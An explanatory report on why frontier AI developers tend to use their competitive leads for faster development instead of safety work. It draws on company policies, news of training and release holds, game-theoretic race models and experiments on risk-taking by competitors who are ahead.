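# Why AI developers tend to spend leads on speed rather than caution

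## What does it mean to spend a lead on speed or on caution?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Usually one developer is somewhat ahead of the rest, and its lead is the number of months a rival would need to match its current capability. The developer spends its lead on caution when it gives up some of those months to test, secure or better understand a model before it trains or releases anything further. It spends its lead on speed when it uses its position to train or release the next model sooner, with no added time for safety work. Frontier developers have more often chosen speed, even while some of their own executives and researchers warned publicly that the technology could escape human control.

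### How a model is made, and where caution costs time

A developer starts building a model with pre-training. It runs a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network, which is a web of simple processing units. Whenever the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Post-training then turns the raw network into a usable assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI for policymakers by more than 100 experts.

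The next step is testing. Evaluations measure whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Red-teamers, people who attack the model on purpose, look for ways around its safeguards, which include training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering its output. The company then releases the model to customers, though its own staff can usually use it earlier. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access. These internal versions often have fewer safeguards.

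Caution can add time to each of these steps. Good tests are slow to build, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. OpenAI encountered this problem in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff using a model built for very long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI cut off their access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and only then restored limited use. Testing more often does not solve the problem, because frequent tests crowd out better ones. Anthropic used to run its full assessment every three months, but relaxed the schedule in 2024 after finding that it pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness.

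Security also uses up part of a lead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reports that containing a model that acts on its own may now require substantial computing power, tighter infrastructure controls and slower training cycles. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains more generally why caution sets a developer back. The money and people used to make a system safe could have been used to build a less constrained one faster, so a developer gives up more by being cautious when being first is more valuable.

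### Release holds and training holds

A developer can wait at two points. A release hold delays or restricts access to a model that already exists, as when Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026. A training hold delays the training of a more capable model. Anthropic announced one on November 30, 2026, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

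OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has one rule for deployment and another for development. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model, and that can force a pause in training. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its growth, decide whether to approve these measures that would slow that growth, and a board committee oversees the decision.

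A developer that is six months ahead and spends four months on testing before doing anything further keeps two months of its lead if its rival's speed does not change. But if the rival starts working 50% faster, it will cover six months of ground in four and draw level on the day the testing ends.

The effect of a hold also depends on whether it delays training or release. In a training hold, the developer's best model doesn't improve, so its capability lead shrinks by four months. In a release hold, the developer can keep training the successor and may still be six months ahead in capability when the tests are done. But it loses four months of sales, and a rival that releases its own version without a hold will reach customers only two months later.

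A developer can also keep using a model internally while holding back its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies already use their best systems to write code and speed up AI research, so a release hold may not slow the next model at all. Anthropic's November announcement included a small measure against this. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Measures like this one, and training holds generally, are forms of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

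When developers pause training, they rarely pause all of it. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it confined the model to more secure research systems. Over the following week the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own figures. Other models' share rose by 17.2% that week, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI slowed its riskiest work but kept most of its overall pace.

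### The pattern, and how much of it outsiders can see

Leading AI developers tend to use their lead to build the next model. By December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cited a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, three days before its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". There are real exceptions to this tendency, including the holds at OpenAI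 and Anthropic.

The evidence for this tendency also comes from what outsiders can observe, and they see releases far better than internal decisions. Once a model is on the market, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all generate information about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such information, and that what the public learns depends on what the company chooses to disclose. An unannounced pause in training looks like slow engineering from outside, and if managers cut a safety test from three weeks to one, outsiders won't know unless somebody tells them. The public record could therefore be missing instances of both caution and haste, and it is hard to say which it misses more.

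### Six explanations

Each of the explanations below implies something different about what would make a leader slow down, and that is what makes them testable.

- Misjudged rivals. A leader that believes its nearest competitor is two months behind, when the real gap is eight, sees no time to spend. Better information about rivals should slow it down, and Askell and colleagues list the correction of harmful misconceptions about AI development among their four remedies. The beliefs in question now have formal consequences. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company undertakes to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell.
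- Leads that vanish quickly. Here the leader judges the gap correctly and the gap is short. What matters is catch-up time, the measured delay between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. A more durable lead should bring more caution. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finish line, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap behind it widens. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company in front, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and has the company use up most of it in a single pause.
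- Investors and revenue. Companies that must keep raising money, or keep a share price up, cannot easily explain an idle quarter. Patient capital should slow them down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week their chief executives talked of slowing down.
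- Competition for users. Every rival launch threatens to draw customers away, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies answering such launches with their own and often cutting planned safety tests short. A leader whose users were less contested should take longer. The explanation needs an advantage in being first, or at least a belief in one, and Askell and colleagues are careful to add that companies entering a market later often do better.
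- Staff incentives. If pay, promotion and prestige go to the people who ship models, a company can hurry without anyone at the top deciding that it should. Different rewards should change the pace. Staff can also pull towards caution: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.
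- The belief that going fast is the responsible course. Anthropic calls its version of this the race to the top: lead the field, so that rivals copy your safety practices. Amodei says the strategy works better from the front, and admits that being in front also speeds up everyone else. On this explanation a leader slows down when its beliefs about risk change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that pausing or slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Amodei now wants developers to slow down, though not to halt training.

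Harm from one developer's haste falls on everyone, so the developer bears only part of it. A company that counted only its own losses would spend too little of its lead on caution, even with accurate information, a long lead and patient shareholders. This problem underlies all six explanations, which describe either what pushes a leader to spend even less on caution or what would have to change for it to spend more.

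### Why motives are hard to separate

Suppose a leading developer moves a launch forward by two weeks after hearing that a competitor is about to release a product. It may have overestimated the competitor, or feared losing customers or a funding round. The team's bonuses may have depended on the date, and the chief executive may have sincerely believed that the more careful company should set the standard. Any of these causes could have led to the same launch on the same day. They also reinforce one another, since a short lead worries investors, and a company that believes it must lead for the world's sake needs revenue to stay ahead.

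We can tell the explanations apart only when one pressure changes and the others stay the same, which seldom happens. In September 2026, for example, Amodei called for slower progress, saying his view of the risk had changed, and the heads of the main rival companies agreed within a day. That same weekend, Martin reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's share sale. Beliefs about danger, expectations about rivals and pressure from investors had all shifted within days, so any slowdown that followed would fit at least three of the explanations.

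Executives' own explanations can't be taken at face value either, because executives have a stake in how their decisions are judged. Competition is the most convenient explanation, since it puts the cause of a company's haste outside the company. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted from *Time* in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). That may well be true, but a company whose real concern was revenue would say the same thing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier companies, likewise describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The number of signatories gives it some weight, but they work for the companies whose conduct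 it explains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects on testing or release dates have to be established in each setting.

Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field is more credible because it counts against Anthropic's own strategy. His claim in the same essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" flatters the company, so it needs outside support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a mixed verdict on it, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that are not obvious from outside.

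Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than words, but they can also be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic presented its November training hold as a precaution that no security incident had prompted. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the public reaction, quotes a commenter who thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were both exploiting the alarm to win federal protection before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. The commenter offered no proof, and a delay of some weeks is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But a company seeking that kind of protection would have reason to make the same sacrifice, so the delay alone does not establish Anthropic's motive.

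## What do formal models of a race predict the leader will do?

Economists and AI researchers have modelled races like this one as games, in which each competitor chooses what serves it best given what the others do. The models predict that competitors will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own. Their predictions about the leader differ. In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader spends its lead on safety. In older models of patent races, the leader often works harder than its pursuers, and in recent models its choice depends on what it expects rivals to do if it slows down.

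### A leader that buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

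Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ, measured in capability rather than months. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the second team must cut its safety below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, because its expected payoff is s. So it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

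With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity rises to 1.0, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. At the lower enmity, the leader can take more precautions than its lead alone would seem to allow, because the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake it. That would carry an 80% risk of disaster, which leaves the second team no better off than losing.

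A leader in this model never uses its advantage to get further ahead, because winning by a wide margin brings no greater reward than winning narrowly. It uses any lead for safety, and a longer lead means more safety until precautions are complete. The result can still be terrible if the lead is short or the enmity between teams is high. But if a developer has a lead of several months and adds no safety work, something outside the model must explain its speed. The model leaves out several possible causes. Its race has a single finish line, so there is no next AI system to train, and there are no customers or investors. Every team also knows exactly how far ahead it is, which real developers don't.

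Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the model. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 67% if both know both capabilities, because teams that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a more mixed effect. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of everyone's capability is safer than private knowledge of one's own, except in very decisive races, where a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

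### A leader that works harder

Economists who study patents reached a very different prediction about the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms working on the same invention, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the experience it has built up. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would lose money on average. If both continue, the early firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, and after that it will never quit. The late firm can work this out in advance, so it drops out at the start, however small the early firm's lead.

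The prediction changes if the follower can jump ahead. Research may go through stages, and the follower may finish a stage first. Or each firm may see the other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In these cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower drops out only when it is far enough behind.

In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), firms choose how much effort to make, and the leader tries harder than the follower. Both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) has the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. A lead in these races is worth extending because a follower that falls far enough behind stops being a threat. If an AI developer paused for four months with a rival close behind, it would give up the chance to pull that far ahead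 and encourage the rival to try harder. Even in these models, though, the leader eventually slows down, because the pressure eases once the gap is wide.

This probably doesn't describe AI well. Several companies have stayed in the AI race while behind, which suggests that they expect to jump ahead. If so, a leader cannot count on scaring them off. Doraszelski (2003) also offers a rival theory in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In the earlier models, a firm's past research either has no effect on its chances or matters only through the stages it has completed. Doraszelski instead assumes that accumulated knowledge keeps raising the chance of a discovery. A firm then tends to ease off as its knowledge grows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. This assumption seems more realistic for AI, because developers use their best models to help build the next ones.

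But one of Doraszelski's own examples fits poorly with the idea that leaders ease off. The Human Genome Project was ahead when the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. The project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and greatly increased its pace, but Celera still finished a draft first.

Laboratory tests of these models have given mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the Harris and Vickers model and found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. In Kassab and Xie (2025), tied players made the most effort, leaders less and followers the least, which is closer to the theory. Both experiments measured investment, which isn't the same as haste. A leader that invests more than its rivals could spend much of the money on safety, but patent-race models don't include a risk of disaster that would make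 this worthwhile.

### A leader with a desperate rival behind it

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two rival states that gradually learn about a new technology. The state that is behind may catch up, and a disaster would harm both. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives it the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of disaster.

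In one worked example, enmity is 0.3, on a scale where 1 would make losing as bad as disaster. The leader deploys its best version if the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version, and above about 20% it waits. If enmity is 0.6, the leader never waits. It still deploys the weaker version even when its best one carries nearly a 50% risk. These figures come from the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, so actual behaviour could be less safe.

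The leader's choice also depends on how its rival reacts to being behind. A rival that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that isn't very hostile waits until it has caught up. But a hostile rival with a reasonable chance of winning cuts corners, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. In that case a clear lead can be more dangerous than a tie. The leader may then take more risks itself to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Some developers similarly defend their speed by arguing that a careful company should finish the race before a careless one. In the model, the leader has this motive only if a disaster would hurt both sides, rather than just the state that caused it.

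### Shared hazard and the price of slowing down

Shared hazard, the harm one developer's haste does to everyone, also pushes developers towards speed more directly. If a disaster would wipe out three equal companies, each one that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but ignores the two-thirds of the industry's loss that would fall on the other two.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms put more into speed and less into safety as the number of competitors grows. Once that number passes a certain threshold, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may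 push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Fear of a shared disaster can also make a firm slow down out of self-interest alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens. In the model, two firms can each change their speed at any time to anything between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

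The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and two firms that are level cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the thresholds, either can happen. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

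In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0 and the hazard is 0.9. If its rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing straight away, so it races, although the difference is only about 1.5%. If the rival is willing to slow down too once it has caught up, the same leader does better by slowing down. This leader gives up its whole lead when it slows down, because it holds back until the follower draws level. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races forever even against a cooperative rival, because a long pause would reduce its growth and still leave it in danger from the models it already had.

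Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, L months after development. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. With a six-month delay and g = ½, that lead equals three months of work at top speed. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms keep pacing only if the delay is below a certain limit. AI developers face this problem because they keep their newest systems in-house for a time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

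Information about rivals therefore makes the race safer in this model, whereas it increased the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. Here a firm can speed up if its rival does, and the threat of that response keeps both firms slow, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies permanent stopping. It begins with a public conversation from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the paper's model, once the danger is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop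 by a definite point. But if each finds out slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Distrust can have the same effect. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be one that would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

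### Putting numbers on the race

Few of these models estimate how much faster competition makes AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does so for three identical developers. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between research on new capabilities and serving customers. Building the second AI earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three.

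In Gan's model, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, that share drops to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

The gap comes from what a developer needs in return for one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the total hazard by more than r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing developer needs a reduction of

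Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Shared hazard turns r into Nr, because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The contest for the prize supplies the other 7.5 points.

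Developers in the race take extra risk because they compete for a prize and because each ignores two-thirds of the hazard from its own research. The share of that risk due to the contest depends on which of these we remove first. If the prize is instead awarded at random, so that speed no longer helps anyone win it, research falls to 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers still compete but each counts all of the hazard from its own research, research falls to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

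Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%:

| Share of the extra risk due to the contest | 75% chance of catastrophe | 25% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed after shared hazard | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, shared hazard explains slightly more than half of the gap on average. Quoting only the 91% figure would greatly overstate the contest's role in the model.

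One developer acting alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Most of that reduction comes from eliminating the restrained developer's own hazard. By Gan's formula for the industry's total hazard, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not slowed down.

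Rivals do not always slow down in response to restraint. With a smaller prize, a little restraint would lead them to speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago News, they expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord carries no penalties and lets each company develop as fast as it likes. In Gan's model, signing it therefore doesn't change the pace, because a developer still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

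The audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan acknowledges that the model cannot show whether the accord's audits would work well.

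### How far to trust the calibration

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put 50% of their computing power into research, which meant the contest had to account for any speed the other forces could not explain. As Gan acknowledges, this choice is largely why the contest dominates the 8.3% threshold. The 69 months is a result of the model, and it changes only moderately when the assumptions change. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends it to 84 months instead of 69.

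The result is more fragile when the danger is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and shared hazard alone push research past 50%, so the contest is not needed to explain that speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed race, so the right figure for the model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. If a company's leaders believed the survey figures, they could race at this speed without caring about the prize.

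Payments from customers don't count towards the developers' payoff either, so a developer in the model loses no income by taking computing power away from its customers or by waiting years to finish a better model. The developer also discounts the future at only about 3% a year. Real companies with investors to satisfy would find a 69-month wait much harder to accept, so the common rule that suited them would probably be faster than Gan's.

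Gan's race has no leader, since the three developers are identical and finish on the same day. This is the model's biggest limitation for predicting what a leader does. The model explains why a whole industry might move too fast, but it doesn't show whether the company in front would behave differently from the others.

Gan's formula for the contest can still give a rough estimate of how a lead changes the incentive to go faster. The extra payoff from arriving a month sooner is κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B), where p is a developer's chance of winning the prize, Π is the size of the prize and B is what the developer keeps even if it loses. With three evenly matched developers, p is one third and the gain is 2.5% a month. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, and its gain is 2.1%. A year's lead therefore weakens the incentive by only about a sixth. This is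 not a full solution of an uneven race, since the rivals would adjust too. But it suggests that the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can be so careful because it knows exactly how much safety it can take on and still win. By contrast, a leader that is a year ahead and still has a 45% chance of losing can always improve its odds by going faster.

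## Do competitors who are ahead take fewer risks?

Formal models assume that every competitor works out its best move, which real people often fail to do. Researchers have also studied how people behave when they are ahead, both in a laboratory version of an AI race and in contests with much larger rewards. Several of these studies found that leaders take fewer risks than the competitors behind them, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, but the effect is usually modest. Other studies found no effect or the opposite one.

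### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each acting as a technology company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The players then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last.

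Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned a few points per round, and more if they played Unsafe. But at the end, a winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the race. Playing Unsafe half the time halved that risk, and a player who lost the race didn't face it.

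At the 90% level, two players who always played Safe could expect 59 points each over nine rounds, the average game length, while two who always played Unsafe could expect about 7. But if one player made a single Unsafe move and the other never responded, the first player's expected payoff rose to about 99. At the 10% level there was little reason for caution, since two players who always played Unsafe could expect slightly more than two who always played Safe.

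Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected more Safe play at the 90% level than at the 60% level, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict behaviour in the race, but it did not.

They added the 10% group later, and its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison.) In this group, 69% of participants were South African, against 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

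### What being ahead changed

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Exploratory searches are more likely than tests planned in advance to produce chance findings. The strongest predictor they found was the opponent's previous move. In a model that also included race position, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

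The effect of being ahead depended on what the players had just done. If both had played Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about 26% (log-odds coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player who would have chosen Unsafe half the time when tied would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead.

For players whose own last move was Unsafe, the model adds an interaction term of +0.466 (p = 0.011). The total is then +0.170, so for them each step of lead raised the odds of another Unsafe move by about 19%. Combining the coefficients in the same way gives four cases:

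| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe, per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

In this game, a player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the opponent, and a lead of one step takes two extra Unsafe moves. So every leader had taken more risks than its opponent. Some leaders then switched to Safe and tended to stay there, while those still taking risks tended to continue. Being ahead may have made the second group bolder, or they may have been people who liked the Unsafe option, who would have ended up ahead more often and kept choosing it whatever their position. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

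For many leaders, continuing to play Unsafe was a mistake. Suppose a player is ahead at the 60% level and the opponent always plays Safe. Another Unsafe move earns 1.4 extra points, but in a nine-round race it also adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 points, an expected loss of roughly 7 points. Continuing made sense only if the opponent might start playing Unsafe and catch up.

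The evidence that being ahead makes people careful is weak, and the paper's title overstates it. The coefficient of −0.296 only just passes the usual significance test, and only in a model that also accounts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, it is −0.238 (p = 0.113). In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). In the simpler models, which estimate one average effect of position for all players, the coefficient is slightly positive, so leaders were no safer overall.

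Even the influence of the opponent's last move is less certain than it looks. Its coefficient is 0.61 in the main analysis but 0.28 (p = 0.057) in the registered model, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players took a lot of risks. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the results as associations and don't claim that one move caused the next.

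If people do copy their opponents, a leader's caution will last only as long as the follower's. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a computer simulation of four simple strategies, in which the successful ones spread. When competition between strategies was strong, always playing Unsafe did best at the 10% level. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Cooperation can also break down late in a race. Kassab and Xie describe a patent-race experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate. Players who started level were more willing to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped as they neared the finish.

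### Fund managers and weightlifters

People behave differently when their careers depend on the result, so evidence from real contests is useful too. Mutual funds invest money pooled from many savers, who move it towards the funds with the best recent results. Managers usually earn more when their fund grows. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) treated each year as a tournament and followed 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They measured risk by volatility, which is how widely a fund's returns swing. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility afterwards more than funds that were winning. This doesn't establish that the winners became careful, because both groups could have taken on more risk.

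Later studies of leading funds disagree. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) used daily data and found that funds in the leading group at the end of June reduced their risk relative to funds in the middle. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco's *Mutual Fund Tournaments* found no tournament behaviour among global and international funds. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* models managers who face limits on betting that prices will fall, and predicts that mid-year winners will choose more volatile portfolios than losers. Several empirical studies fit that prediction.

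Weightlifting shows leaders' intentions more clearly, because lifters must announce a weight before they attempt it. A heavier weight adds more to the score, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters make six attempts and their ranking changes often, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition.

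Athletes in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they did in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and after 17th athletes' risk-taking was no longer distinguishable from the leader's, presumably because a medal was out of reach. Even in sixth place the difference was modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the athlete in sixth place accepted roughly 2 points more risk of failure than the leader.

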